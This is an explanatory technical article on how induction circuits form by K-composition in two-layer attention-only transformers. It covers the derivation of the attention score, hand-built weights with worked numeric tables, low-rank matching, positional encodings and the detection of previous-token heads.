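# Induction circuits built by K-composition in two-layer attention-only transformers

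## Background: attention-only transformers and the induction task

An induction circuit is a mechanism in a transformer language model that continues a sequence that has already appeared in the model's input. A circuit here means a part of a network that performs a computation a person can follow. The simplest induction circuit consists of two attention heads in successive layers, where the second head depends on the output of the first. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described it in December 2021, in models small enough to analyze with linear algebra. Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, counts it among the best understood circuits in language models.

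Take a text that begins "Mr. Dursley was the director of a firm called Grunnings" and, a few sentences later, has got as far as "Mrs. Durs". A language model receives text in pieces called tokens, and the tokenizer in this case cuts " Dursley" into three of them: " D", "urs" and "ley". After the second "urs" the best prediction is "ley", and the grounds for it lie in the text itself, since "ley" came next the last time. The example comes from *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post on the Alignment Forum that tests the circuit in a small model. With A for the repeated token and B for the one that followed it, the rule is:

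[A][B] … [A] → [B]

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out that the rule applies whatever A and B are. They explain the name by analogy with inductive reasoning: if B followed A earlier in a text, B is likely to follow A again. The inference draws on the current text rather than the training data, so it ought to work even on sequences nobody has written. They therefore test for induction heads by giving the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raises that token's probability (copying). Ordinary prose would be a weaker test, because a model may have learned in training that "ley" tends to follow "urs".

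This definition covers only behaviour. According to the same group, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the term, used it more vaguely for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Under the behavioural definition, a head can pass the random-token test without anyone having shown that it uses the two-head route. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the behaviour that route explains.

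Training can produce an induction circuit because it helps the model predict repeated text. Most next tokens are hard to predict with any confidence, but text repeats itself. Names recur, for example, and a forum reply quotes the comment above it. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Nanda gave the example of a repeated passage of thirty tokens. A model that recognises the repetition after the first five can predict the other twenty-five with little difficulty.

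### From tokens to predictions

A typical vocabulary holds about 50,000 tokens. The embedding matrix, W_E, has one column for each token, and embedding a token means picking out its column, a vector of 768 numbers in most of Anthropic's small models. At the other end of the model, the unembedding matrix, W_U, turns a vector of that length into one number per vocabulary token. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 4, 0 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. The model predicts the next token in this way at every position in the text. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token.

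The residual stream runs between the embedding and the unembedding. Each position in the text has its own vector, which starts as the embedding of the token there. Every head in the first layer reads from these vectors and adds its output to them, and the heads in the second layer then read from the sums and add their own outputs. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. Whatever a head adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

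A single head works with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream has (64 versus 768 in these models), so it reads from one small subspace and writes to another. Two heads can therefore use the same stream with little effect on each other. They interact when the later head reads from directions the earlier one wrote to.

### What an attention head computes

Attention heads are the only components of a transformer that move information between positions. A head moves information from a source position j, with residual stream vector x_j, to a destination position i, with residual stream vector x_i.

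Four weight matrices define the head. W_Q turns x_i into a query and W_K turns x_j into a key, each a vector of 64 numbers. The dot product of query and key is the attention score from i to j. A causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever the source comes later than the destination, so the model cannot use the tokens it has to predict. A softmax over the remaining scores gives the attention pattern, which for each destination is a set of positive weights A_ij that add up to one.

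The other two matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what information the head moves. W_V turns each source vector into a value, which also has 64 numbers. The head averages the values, weighted by the attention pattern. W_O maps this average back to 768 numbers, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at i.

A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it has no direct way to switch off. When an induction head finds nothing to match, it attends instead to a special token at the start of the text. Value vectors at positions used this way tend to be small, so the head moves very little information from them.

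Queries, keys and values are only intermediate results, and substituting their definitions removes them:

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_QK x_j, with W_QK = W_Q^T W_K

output(i) = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, with W_OV = W_O W_V

The matrix W_QK is the head's QK circuit, and W_OV is its OV circuit. (This is Nanda's usage. Elhage and colleagues use "QK circuit" for the longer product that also includes the embedding.) Both are 768 by 768 matrices with rank at most 64. Doubling every entry of W_Q and halving every entry of W_K changes neither W_QK nor the head's behavior, so it is better to study the products than the separate factors.

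The QK circuit determines where a head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes when it attends there. The attention weight sets how much of a source's content is written to each destination, but the content itself is the same for every destination.

### What one layer can do

A model with no attention layers only embeds and unembeds the current token, so its logits are W_U W_E t, where t is that token. At best, it can approximate bigram statistics, which are how often each token follows each other token. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" following "Barack".

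A layer of attention adds another term for each head, which lets earlier tokens affect the prediction. The same paper shows that a one-layer attention-only model amounts to a bigram table plus many skip-trigrams, which are patterns of the form "A … B C" where A can appear anywhere before B. In the skip-trigram "keep … in mind", for example, the QK circuit makes the head attend from "in" to "keep", and the OV circuit uses "keep" to raise the logit for "mind".

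The split between the two circuits produces a characteristic error. Suppose one head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". It must then also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at", because the contribution of "keep" does not depend on which token attended to it. Elhage and colleagues found that such errors were very common in the weights of their one-layer models.

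One-layer models do a good deal of copying. By one summary statistic, 10 of the 12 heads in a model that Elhage and colleagues examined copied significantly. These heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raise the probability of those tokens. Such a head might even complete the second "Durs" correctly if it had learned in training that "ley" is likely to follow "urs". The paper reports a similar case. Its tokenizer keeps " Ralph" whole after a space but otherwise splits the name into "R" and "alph", and some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph".

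All of this depends on pairings stored in the weights, which don't help when the tokens are random. In a first layer, the score between the current "urs" and an earlier "ley" depends on those two tokens and their positions. The vector at "ley" is the embedding of "ley", and it would be the same if the previous token had been "Brad". It therefore doesn't indicate that "urs" came just before "ley", which is the information induction depends on.

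### How heads combine

A head in the second layer can use the missing fact if a first-layer head has written it into the residual stream. Two heads compose when the later one makes real use of the earlier one's output. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of composition according to which weight matrix (W_Q, W_K or W_V) reads the earlier head's output.

- Q-composition: the later head forms its queries from what an earlier head wrote at the destination.
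- K-composition: the later head forms its keys from what an earlier head wrote at the source.
- V-composition: the later head forms its values from what an earlier head wrote at the source, so that it passes on information which has already moved once.

According to Elhage and colleagues, induction needs K-composition. A previous-token head in the first layer records at the first "ley" that the preceding token was "urs". The induction head in the second layer uses this information to build its key at that position, and it builds its query at the second "urs" from that token's own embedding. The key and query match, so the head attends to the first "ley". Its value comes from the embedding of "ley", which its OV circuit converts into a higher logit for "ley". Here the first head affects the prediction only by helping to determine where the second head attends.

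### Anthropic's models

The 2021 paper was an early attempt to reverse-engineer language models, much as a programmer turns a compiled program back into readable source code. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah, who led the project, discovered induction heads, and Nelson Elhage created the small models in which the team studied them.

In a standard transformer, attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which apply a non-linear function to each position separately. Elhage and colleagues left the MLP layers out of those models because attention heads posed problems that earlier work on circuits in image models had not faced, and these problems were easier to treat in isolation. They had also had much less success in understanding MLP layers, and they called the omission a major weakness of the work.

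Without MLP layers, a model's logits are a linear function of its tokens once the attention patterns are fixed, so one can multiply the matrices along any path from input to output. The models still contain one other non-linear step, layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream vector each time a layer reads it. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" folds most of that step into the neighbouring weights and treats the rest as a variable scaling factor.

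Leaving out the MLP layers makes attention-only transformers less realistic. These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and attention-only models predict text poorly, so nobody uses them in practice.

The models had zero, one or two layers. They usually had 12 heads per layer with a head size of 64, giving a residual stream of 768 dimensions, though one example had 32 heads of size 128. The context was 2,048 tokens, and a head could attend to any earlier position in it. The models represented word order by adding sinusoidal position vectors to the inputs of W_Q and W_K only. Positions could therefore influence where a head attended but never entered the residual stream directly. This rules out a different design for induction heads based on arithmetic with positions.

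Other groups' two-layer models differ from these. For example, the one in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* has 8 heads per layer. Nanda warned in the interview with Filan that results could differ between Anthropic's models, Redwood Research's and his own, and that exactly how a model handles position can matter. He considered the strict two-head circuit correct and important, but thought more might be going on.

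Induction heads also appear outside toy models. Olsson and colleagues reported them in every model they studied with more than one layer. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) used a causal intervention to locate token-copying heads in large language models, and ablating those heads left the models unable to copy sequences token by token. The mechanism is much harder to trace through the weights of large models, so the proposed circuit can be inspected most closely in the two-layer case.

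### Kinds of evidence

Different methods support different claims about the circuit. Reading the weights can show that two heads have the right structure to match and copy, but not how much the model relies on them in ordinary text. Ablation, which removes or replaces a head's output, tests whether the head matters but not how it works. Causal scrubbing and path patching are more specific, because the experimenter lets the true input through along only some paths and measures how much of the model's performance remains. Replicating a result in independently trained models helps show that it is not peculiar to one network. Observing the model during training can show when the heads form and what else changes at the same time, but this evidence is correlational unless someone also intervenes on the architecture or the training. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge this limit for much of their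 evidence on large models.

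## Deriving the two-head circuit from the equations

The attention score of a second-layer head is a sum of many terms, one of which is the induction mechanism. Writing out the sum shows which term this is, what form the weights must take for the head to attend to the right token, and how large the scores must be in a context of 2,048 tokens.

### Expanding the second-layer score

Let t_i be the one-hot vector for the token at position i. It has 50,000 entries, all zero except for a 1 in that token's row. Before the first layer, the residual stream at i holds the token's embedding, x_0(i) = W_E t_i. A first-layer head can only compare two such embeddings:

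score(i, j) = x_0(i)^T W_QK x_0(j) = t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_E) t_j

By the end of the first layer, each of its twelve heads has added an output to the stream:

x_1(i) = x_0(i) + Σ_h Σ_k A^h_ik W_OV^h x_0(k)

Here h runs over the heads and k over the positions up to i. A second-layer head reads x_1 at both the destination and the source:

score(i, j) = x_1(i)^T W_QK x_1(j)

Each side is a sum of thirteen vectors, the embedding and twelve head outputs, so multiplying the two sides out gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term corresponds to one path from the tokens to the score. The terms fall into four groups.

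| Group | Terms | Query built from | Key built from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | the embedding at i | the embedding at j |
| Q-composition | 12 | a first-layer head's output at i | the embedding at j |
| K-composition | 12 | the embedding at i | a first-layer head's output at j |
| Joint Q and K | 144 | a first-layer head's output at i | a first-layer head's output at j |

The first-layer attention weights A^h_ik depend on the text through a softmax, but the expansion treats them as known numbers, which one can record by running the model once. With those numbers fixed, each term is a product of weight matrices, and one can study each term separately.

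The count also leaves out the position vectors. Including them gives fourteen vectors on each side and 196 terms. The 27 extra terms can make a head attend more to recent sources, for example, but they aren't used to match tokens, and the derivation sets them to zero.

The direct term compares the current token with the source token, as in a one-layer model, so it carries no information about what came before the source. The joint terms can support longer matches. Elhage and colleagues report that some two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends a little further back than the previous token. They presume this head supports a joint term that compares the token before the destination with the token two places before the source. Added to a one-token match, such a term would favour a source whose two preceding tokens match the current token and the one before it.

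In some other architectures, induction depends mainly on a joint term that combines Q- and K-composition. Masked diffusion language models fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so the destination token's embedding cannot serve as the query. According to *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), first-layer heads that copy a neighbouring token help build both the query at the hidden position and the key at the source. The standard circuit is simpler because the current token is visible and its embedding can serve as the query.

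### The K-composition term

Suppose one first-layer head always attends to the previous position, so that its weight A_jk is 1 when k = j − 1 and 0 otherwise. Call its output matrix W_OV^prev. Its K-composition term is then

Σ_k A_jk x_0(i)^T W_QK W_OV^prev x_0(k) = t_i^T W t_{j−1}

with W = W_E^T W_QK W_OV^prev W_E

The rightmost factor, W_E, embeds the token before the source. W_OV^prev turns that embedding into the vector the previous-token head writes at the source. W_QK scores this vector against the current token's embedding at the destination, which W_E^T supplies. The product is a token-to-token matrix, with a row for each possible current token and a column for each possible predecessor of the source. The one-hot vectors on either side select a single entry.

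Elhage and colleagues write this term as Id ⊗ A^{h_−1} ⊗ W. The three factors describe the query side, the key side and the comparison between them. The identity matrix, Id, means that the query information comes from the destination itself. A^{h_−1} is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, which moved the key information forward one position. The direct term has Id in the first two places, and a Q-composition term has the attention pattern first and Id second.

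Now let W have s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score is s if the token before the source matches the current token, and 0 otherwise. The high-scoring sources are exactly the positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the sequence "A B … A", the second A therefore attends to B.

The score does not depend on the token at the source, so the mechanism can work for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. A one-layer model that copies "ley" after "urs" needs a large entry for that particular pair, in a matrix with 2.5 billion entries. Induction needs only the 50,000 diagonal entries of W, one for each token. Researchers have used the eigenvalues of W to test whether trained models have such a matrix.

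*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) shows that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve this task. Size here is the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of numerical precision. If the vocabulary is no larger than the sequence length n, a two-layer transformer can solve the task with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and precision that grows as log n. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states that a single layer cannot solve the task if its size grows more slowly than n.

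These results concern long sequences and don't establish whether a one-layer model of ordinary size can perform the task. With 12 heads and 768 dimensions, even one bit of precision gives a size of 9,216, well above the context length of 2,048. A one-layer model of that size might be large enough in principle. The theorem does show that a two-layer model can perform the task at a much smaller size.

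### From the match to the prediction

Finding the right source is half of the task, and the induction head's OV circuit does the rest. If the head attends to source j with weight A_ij, it adds the following to the logits at i:

Σ_j A_ij W_U W_OV^ind W_E t_j

The product W_U W_OV^ind W_E is another token-to-token matrix. If its diagonal is large, attending to B raises the logit for B.

The residual stream at the source position also contains the previous-token head's record of A, so an induction head that copied everything there would raise the logit for A as well. This effect is a V-composition term with the matrix W_U W_OV^ind W_OV^prev W_E, which must be small for clean induction. The head's keys must therefore depend on the record of A, but its values must not, which is possible because W_K and W_V are separate matrices.

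The formula also covers tokens that have occurred several times. If A appeared three times, followed twice by B and once by C, the three matching sources have equal scores and each gets about a third of the attention. B therefore receives two thirds, which is its share of the continuations so far. But the head adds to logits rather than probabilities, so the softmax exaggerates the difference. With a copying strength of 10, B's logit rises by 6.7 and C's by 3.3. If nothing else affected the logits, B would be about 28 times as probable as C, although it followed A only twice as often.

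### Weights that implement the circuit

One can write down matrices that do all of this. The Transformer Circuits Thread, the site that published the 2021 paper, has a problem set in which readers build such a pair of heads by hand.

This example uses a vocabulary of five tokens (START, A, B, C and D) and a residual stream of ten dimensions. Dimensions 1 to 5 hold the current token as a one-hot vector, and dimensions 6 to 10 start at zero.

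- W_OV^prev copies dimensions 1 to 5 of the source into dimensions 6 to 10 of the destination.
- W_QK links each of dimensions 1 to 5 at the destination with the matching one of dimensions 6 to 10 at the source, with weight 8.
- W_OV^ind reads dimensions 1 to 5 of the source and ignores the rest.

W_QK does not link dimensions 1 to 5 at the destination with the same dimensions at the source, so the direct term is zero. Only the previous-token head's K-composition term remains.

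Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, give a more general construction, which does not need a separate dimension for each token. They assign every token k a random vector w_k, and every position a random vector too. Such vectors have length close to 1, and in d dimensions the dot product of two different ones is only of order 1/√d. A matrix can then store associations as a sum of outer products. For the induction head they set the QK circuit to

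Σ_k w_k (Φ w_k)^T

where Φ is the OV circuit of the previous-token head. With w_a as the query and Φ w_b as the key, this gives a score near 1 if a = b and near 0 otherwise. Two similar sums make the other head attend to the previous position and turn the copied token into a logit. Multiplying the QK matrices by a constant makes the attention sharper.

Φ is a random matrix in this construction, so Φ w_k is nearly orthogonal to w_k. This keeps the record of the previous token separate from the embedding of the current one in the stream they share. Bietti and colleagues assume that d is large enough that the leftover dot products don't affect the result, but they do not work out how large that is. Their main experiments use 65 characters as tokens and 128-dimensional vectors, with one head per layer that uses all 128 dimensions. Each head therefore has more dimensions than there are tokens,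 whereas Anthropic's heads have far fewer dimensions than tokens.

### A worked example

The hand-built model receives the sequence START A B C A. The last A, at position 4, is the destination. If the previous-token head works perfectly, the key at each position after START holds the preceding token. START has no predecessor, so at that position the head can only attend to START itself.

Real previous-token heads also put some attention on other positions. The last two columns of the table assume the head puts 90% of its attention on the previous position and 10% on the current one. A source position then scores 7.2 if the token before it is A and 0.8 if its own token is A.

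| Source | Token before it | Score, perfect head | Attention | Score, 90/10 head | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: START | none | 0 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 1: A | START | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.8 | 0.0017 |
| 2: B | A | 8 | 0.9987 | 7.2 | 0.9952 |
| 3: C | B | 0 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 4: A | C | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.8 | 0.0017 |

In the perfect case, B's score is 8, whose exponential is about 2,981. The four other sources contribute 1 each, so B's share is 2,981/2,985, or about 0.999. Diverting a tenth of the first head's attention lowers this share only to 0.995, because the softmax depends on differences between scores and B's score is still 6.4 above the next-highest score. With a copying strength of 10, the perfect circuit adds almost 10 to the logit for B and less than 0.01 to any other.

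A strength of 8 looks ample here because the sequence has only five tokens. With one match among 2,048 positions and all other scores at zero, B's share would be 2,981/(2,981 + 2,047), or 59%. Reaching 99% would require a strength of at least 12.2. The required strength grows with the logarithm of the context length, so doubling the context adds only about 0.7.

### When nothing matches

If the last token is instead D, which has not appeared before, every K-composition score is 0 and the softmax gives each of the five positions a weight of 0.2. The head would then add a blend of all the earlier tokens to the prediction. In practice, induction heads attend to the start token in this situation, as described in the background section. The K-composition term does not produce this resting behaviour, so another term must.

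A constant score for START would be enough. If START scores 4 for every destination, it gets 93% of the attention in the sequence ending in D. In the sequence ending in A, START gets under 2% and B still gets 98%. The constant can come from the direct term, if all token embeddings share a component that W_QK links to START, or from a bias in the query.

The same resting behaviour appears in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Li, Benna and colleagues (2024) gave the model a random sequence followed by a repeat. Head 5.1 attended mostly to the beginning-of-sequence token during the first pass. During the repeat, it attended mostly to the token that had followed the current token in the first pass.

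### Matching 50,000 tokens in 64 dimensions

The derivation so far has used a W with 50,000 equal entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That matrix has rank 50,000, but a W built from heads of this size has rank at most 64, because the induction head's keys and queries have only 64 dimensions. The previous-token head imposes the same limit because it also moves only 64 numbers.

However, attention only requires the diagonal entry in each row to exceed the others by a wide enough margin, even if the others are not zero, and a low-rank matrix can satisfy this condition. For example, we can assign a random 64-dimensional unit vector u_a to each token a and set the entry of W for tokens a and b to s (u_a · u_b). The diagonal entries then equal s, while the dot product of two different vectors has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√64, or 1/8.

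The softmax compares only tokens in the context, so there are at most 2,047 false candidates here. A standard bound on their expected largest dot product is √(2 ln 2,047 / 64), or about 0.49. With s = 16, the true match scores 16 and the highest-scoring false match about 7.8, so the true match gets roughly 3,600 times the weight.

The smaller false matches matter more because there are many of them. Their scores have a standard deviation of 2, and their exponentials add up to about 15,000. The true match has a score of 16, and the exponential of 16 is 8.9 million, so it keeps about 99.8% of the attention. The next table compares the attention on the true match with what an ideal diagonal W would give.

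| Match strength s | Ideal diagonal W | Random vectors in 64 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59% | 47% |
| 12 | 98.8% | 96% |
| 16 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

Formal results on attention capacity also suggest that a small key dimension is enough to match many items. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, gives each of m items a random signature of plus and minus ones and proves that, with high probability, a key dimension proportional to log m is enough to separate every correct pair from every incorrect one. A head that works on the whole vocabulary also works on any text, because removing items from the context only removes distractors. *Direct access attention* (2026) bounds how many separate pairs softmax attention can recall from its context. The bound grows exponentially with the total key dimension until it reaches the context length.

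Adler's proof for that case assumes that each item has its own dimension in the residual stream, but real embeddings represent 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions. He shows that, for arbitrary pairings under such compression, the total key dimension must grow roughly as m log m divided by the width of the stream. For Anthropic's models, this is about 700 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, or eleven heads of 64 dimensions each.

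Induction avoids this requirement because it pairs each token with itself. Both sides can apply the same projection from 768 dimensions to 64, so equal embeddings give equal vectors and the head does not have to store a separate association for each token. Adler's lower bound applies to heads that must be able to represent any pairing, so it does not apply here.

The argument treats embeddings as random vectors, but trained embeddings are not random. Related tokens tend to have similar embeddings, so their dot products will often be well above those of random pairs, and the head will partly match related tokens as well as identical ones. This can be useful for prediction, and Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads as repeating earlier sequences both exactly and approximately. Even with random embeddings, a random projection leaves some vectors longer than others. Match strength would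 vary between tokens with a standard deviation of about 18%, so induction should work better for some tokens than for others.

Interference from the rest of the stream is harder to dismiss, because the key at the source also picks up the source token's embedding and the outputs of eleven other heads. If W_K read the embedding as strongly as it reads the previous-token head's output, the variance of the false scores would double and the true match's share would fall to about 99%. If it also read all the other heads' outputs that strongly, the match would be indistinguishable from the noise. W_K therefore has to read more strongly from the directions in which the previous-token head writes. Some overlap with other directions is likely, since twelve heads of 64 dimensions could fill all 768 dimensions of the stream, and the embeddings need space too.

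Copying is also limited to 64 dimensions, and it faces more competition because the final softmax compares all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary rather than the 2,048 in the context. With random vectors and full attention on B, a copying strength of 16 would give B a probability of about 96%, and a strength of 20 would give it 99.8%. These figures are for a single induction head, but several can share the copying.

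The resting score for START must be high enough to outweigh about 2,000 small false matches combined, but low enough for one true match to outweigh it. With s = 16, a score of 12 would work, giving START about 92% of the attention when there is no true match and under 2% when there is one.

### Layer normalisation and biases

In the equations above, each head reads the residual stream directly, but in the actual models layer normalisation comes first. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, divides the result by its standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Everything except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, so Elhage and colleagues could fold it into the weights. The division remains because the standard deviation depends on the vector.

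In the second-layer score, the division introduces two scale factors:

score(i, j) = x_1(i)^T W_QK x_1(j) / (σ_i σ_j)

Here σ_i and σ_j are the standard deviations of the two vectors, and W_QK includes the merged weights. The destination's factor is the same for every source, so it sharpens or flattens the attention pattern without changing the order of the sources. The source's factor can change the order. If the stream's standard deviation is 20% higher at B than at the other sources, a match score of 16 drops to 13.3, and B's share in the full-length example falls from 99.8% to about 98%.

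Each normalisation factor depends on everything in the stream at its position, so an unrelated head that writes a large vector at B weakens the match there. The 169 terms are therefore not quite independent, but for any one pair of positions the division rescales them all equally and preserves their relative sizes. Paths through different layers are harder to compare, which Elhage and colleagues consider the main drawback of their treatment. The first layer's normalisation is easier to handle because it acts only on the embeddings, so one can apply it to W_E in advance.

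Biases are easier to handle, because one can represent them as ordinary weights by adding a dimension to the stream that always equals 1. A bias in the keys adds the same amount to every source's score for a given destination, and the softmax cancels it. A bias in the queries adds an amount that depends on the source, so it can favour START. Most implementations also divide every score by the square root of the head dimension, a factor of 8 here. The derivation absorbs that factor into W_QK, so a match strength of 16 corresponds to a raw dot product of 128.

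None of these corrections prevents the circuit from working, and the hand-built weights show that two attention layers can implement it, but training won't necessarily produce those weights. For a trained model to use this circuit, a first-layer head must attend to the previous token, W must have a strong diagonal, and the remaining terms must not outweigh the match. A model that stores positions in its residual stream could even produce the same behaviour through Q-composition, as Li and colleagues describe, with a first-layer head that finds where the current token occurred before.

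## The previous-token head: where it attends and what it writes

The QK circuit of a previous-token head must attend to the previous position, whatever the tokens are, and its OV circuit must write information about the token there to the current position. A head can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

### Selecting the position one back

In Anthropic's models, W_Q and W_K receive x_i + p_i, where p_i encodes position i. The vector p_i consists of pairs of numbers (cos ωi, sin ωi), with a different frequency ω for each pair. Each pair is a point on a circle, and moving one position along the text turns that point through the angle ω. Elhage and colleagues point out that a shift in position is therefore a rotation, which a matrix can perform. If W_Q turns every pair back by one step and W_K leaves the pairs alone, the positional part of the query at i equals that of the key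 at i − 1. The positional score becomes a sum of cosines:

score(i, j) = Σ_ω c_ω cos(ω(i − 1 − j))

Here c_ω is the head's weight on frequency ω. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at j = i − 1. In the problem set on the Transformer Circuits Thread, readers build such a head with four-dimensional queries and keys, enough for two frequencies.

The head needs several frequencies to produce a sharp peak at the previous token. In the standard encoding, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, so it completes almost exactly seven turns in 44 tokens. A head that used only this pair would score the position 45 back almost as highly as the previous one. The slowest pairs never repeat within the context, but they barely move between neighbouring tokens.

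A head with 64-dimensional queries can combine 32 pairs. If it uses the 32 fastest of the 384 available and gives each a weight of 1, the previous position scores 32, the current position and the position two back each score about 24, and every other position scores less than half the maximum. After the softmax, the two positions that score 24 each get about 0.04% of the attention. They tie because a cosine is symmetric about its peak. If the peak is blunter, they are the first positions to gain attention.

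Tokens affect the score too, since W_QK also acts on x_i and x_j. The post *positional kernels of attention heads* splits each key into a positional part and a content part. The scores from the two parts add, so after exponentiation a source's attention weight is proportional to a positional factor times a content factor. The positional factors, normalized to sum to one, form the head's positional kernel. In the first layer, this is the pattern the head would have on a text made of one repeated token. A content score 3 higher than the other sources' multiplies a source's relative weight by about 20, enough to redirect a head whose kernel has only a shallow peak.

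*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* separates the effects of position and token embeddings in a two-layer attention-only model from TransformerLens, an interpretability library. With position embeddings alone, head 0.3's attention scores peak one position back, and the current position and the one two back have roughly equal second-highest scores, as in a sum of cosines. Practically all the attention then goes to the previous token. With token embeddings alone, all of it goes to the start token. With both, on random tokens, the head divides most of its attention between the previous token and the start token, while the current position and the one two back get about 7% each.

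### Other ways of encoding position

Redwood Research's model handles position in the same way as Anthropic's. *Induction heads illustrated* explains that a head in such a model cannot copy positional information from one place in the text to another. This does not limit the previous-token head, which only has to move token information.

Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position instead of adding a position vector, so their dot product depends on the distance between them. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) construct a previous-token head by making all the keys identical and setting every query to the same vector turned by one step. The score is again a sum of cosines that peaks at i − 1. They prove that such a head can put as much of its attention as desired on the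 previous token, up to any fixed text length. The construction needs something in the queries and keys that doesn't vary with the token, such as a component shared by all the embeddings.

Gemma 7B appears to have learned something very similar. Barbero and colleagues found two heads in its first layer, one that attends to the previous token and another that attends to the current one. Both heads rely on the highest frequencies, although the model as a whole mostly uses the lowest.

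A head that reads only token embeddings, with no positional encoding, provably cannot attend reliably to the previous token. If a token appears twice in the text, both occurrences have the same key, so the head must attend to them equally. An earlier layer can supply the missing positional information by using the causal mask, since a head that attends evenly to everything gives the start token less weight later in the text. In *Real-Time Research Recording*, Nanda trained a model without positional embeddings to predict the previous token, and two layers were enough for it to recover the positions. Induction takes more depth in this setting. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives a construction with three layers.

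GPT-2 takes a third approach and adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream itself. *gpt2 positional encs* shows that these position embeddings are close to orthogonal to the token embeddings, so later layers can read the two separately with little interference.

Learned position vectors need not form circles. In the toy model of *Sparse attention 4*, the previous position's vector has the opposite sign to the others along one direction, and W_QK favours pairs with opposite signs. This works for a single destination. For it to work at every destination, the signs would have to alternate along the text, and the positions three and five back would then match just as well as the previous one.

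The position encoding also affects how evenly the head attends to the previous token across positions. According to *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, how strongly a model with absolute position vectors learns to attend from position t to t − 1 depends on how often the first occurrence of the repeated token fell at t − 1 in training. With relative encoding, the head attends to the previous token equally strongly at any text length. But when the text contains tokens from outside the training distribution, only the model with absolute positions still attends to the previous token effectively.

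### Keeping the record separate

The head attends to the previous token and adds W_OV^prev x_{j−1} to the residual stream at position j, which already holds the embedding of the token at j. The induction head has to distinguish "the current token is A" from "the previous token was A". If the previous-token head copied embeddings into the directions they already occupy, the stream would hold the sum of the two embeddings. "A after B" and "B after A" would then produce the same vector, and no later matrix could separate them.

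The next table shows the damage on the five-token sequence START A B C A. It compares the hand-built circuit, which records the previous token in separate dimensions, with a version that writes the record into the same dimensions as the current token. The match strength is 8, and the destination is the last A.

| Source | Token before it | Score, separate | Attention | Score, shared | Attention |
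|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: START | none | 0 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.0000 |
| 1: A | START | 0 | 0.0003 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 2: B | A | 8 | 0.9987 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 3: C | B | 0 | 0.0003 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 4: A | C | 0 | 0.0003 | 16 | 0.9990 |

In the shared version, the query and the key at position 4 both contain A and C, so the last A matches itself on both tokens. The induction head therefore attends to the current position and copies both tokens. With a copying strength of 10, it raises the logits for A and C by about 10 each and the logit for B by less than 0.01.

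The OV circuit avoids this because it can read from one subspace and write to another that embeddings use little. The residual stream usually has enough spare dimensions. Elhage and colleagues analysed the embeddings and unembeddings of models with wide residual streams and found most of the variation in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. In some synthetic models, a first OV matrix left at its random initial values is enough to keep the record separate from the embedding.

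Large models also distinguish the two kinds of information. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) break attention scores in Claude Haiku 3.5 into interactions between features, which are interpretable directions in the model's activations. They describe literal induction as a match between a "current token is X" feature in the query and a "token after X" feature in the key.

### Detection scores

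To find previous-token heads, researchers usually measure attention just below the diagonal of the attention pattern, where each destination meets the position before it. For a text of T tokens, the score is

(1 / (T − 1)) Σ_{i=1}^{T−1} A_{i,i−1}

averaged over many texts. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, compute it for large language models on 100 prompts, each a block of 25 random tokens followed by a copy of the block. An exact previous-token head scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.07 on texts of this length.

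Random tokens remove the effect of familiar word pairs, so a high score indicates that the head responds to position. For the same reason, the score is weak evidence of what the head does on particular words in ordinary text. The score is also an average, so a score of 0.5 could come from a head that always puts half its attention on the previous token, which would halve every match score, or from one that attends perfectly at half the positions and not at all at the others. Song and colleagues choose in advance how many previous-token heads to count, then take that many of the top-scoring heads.

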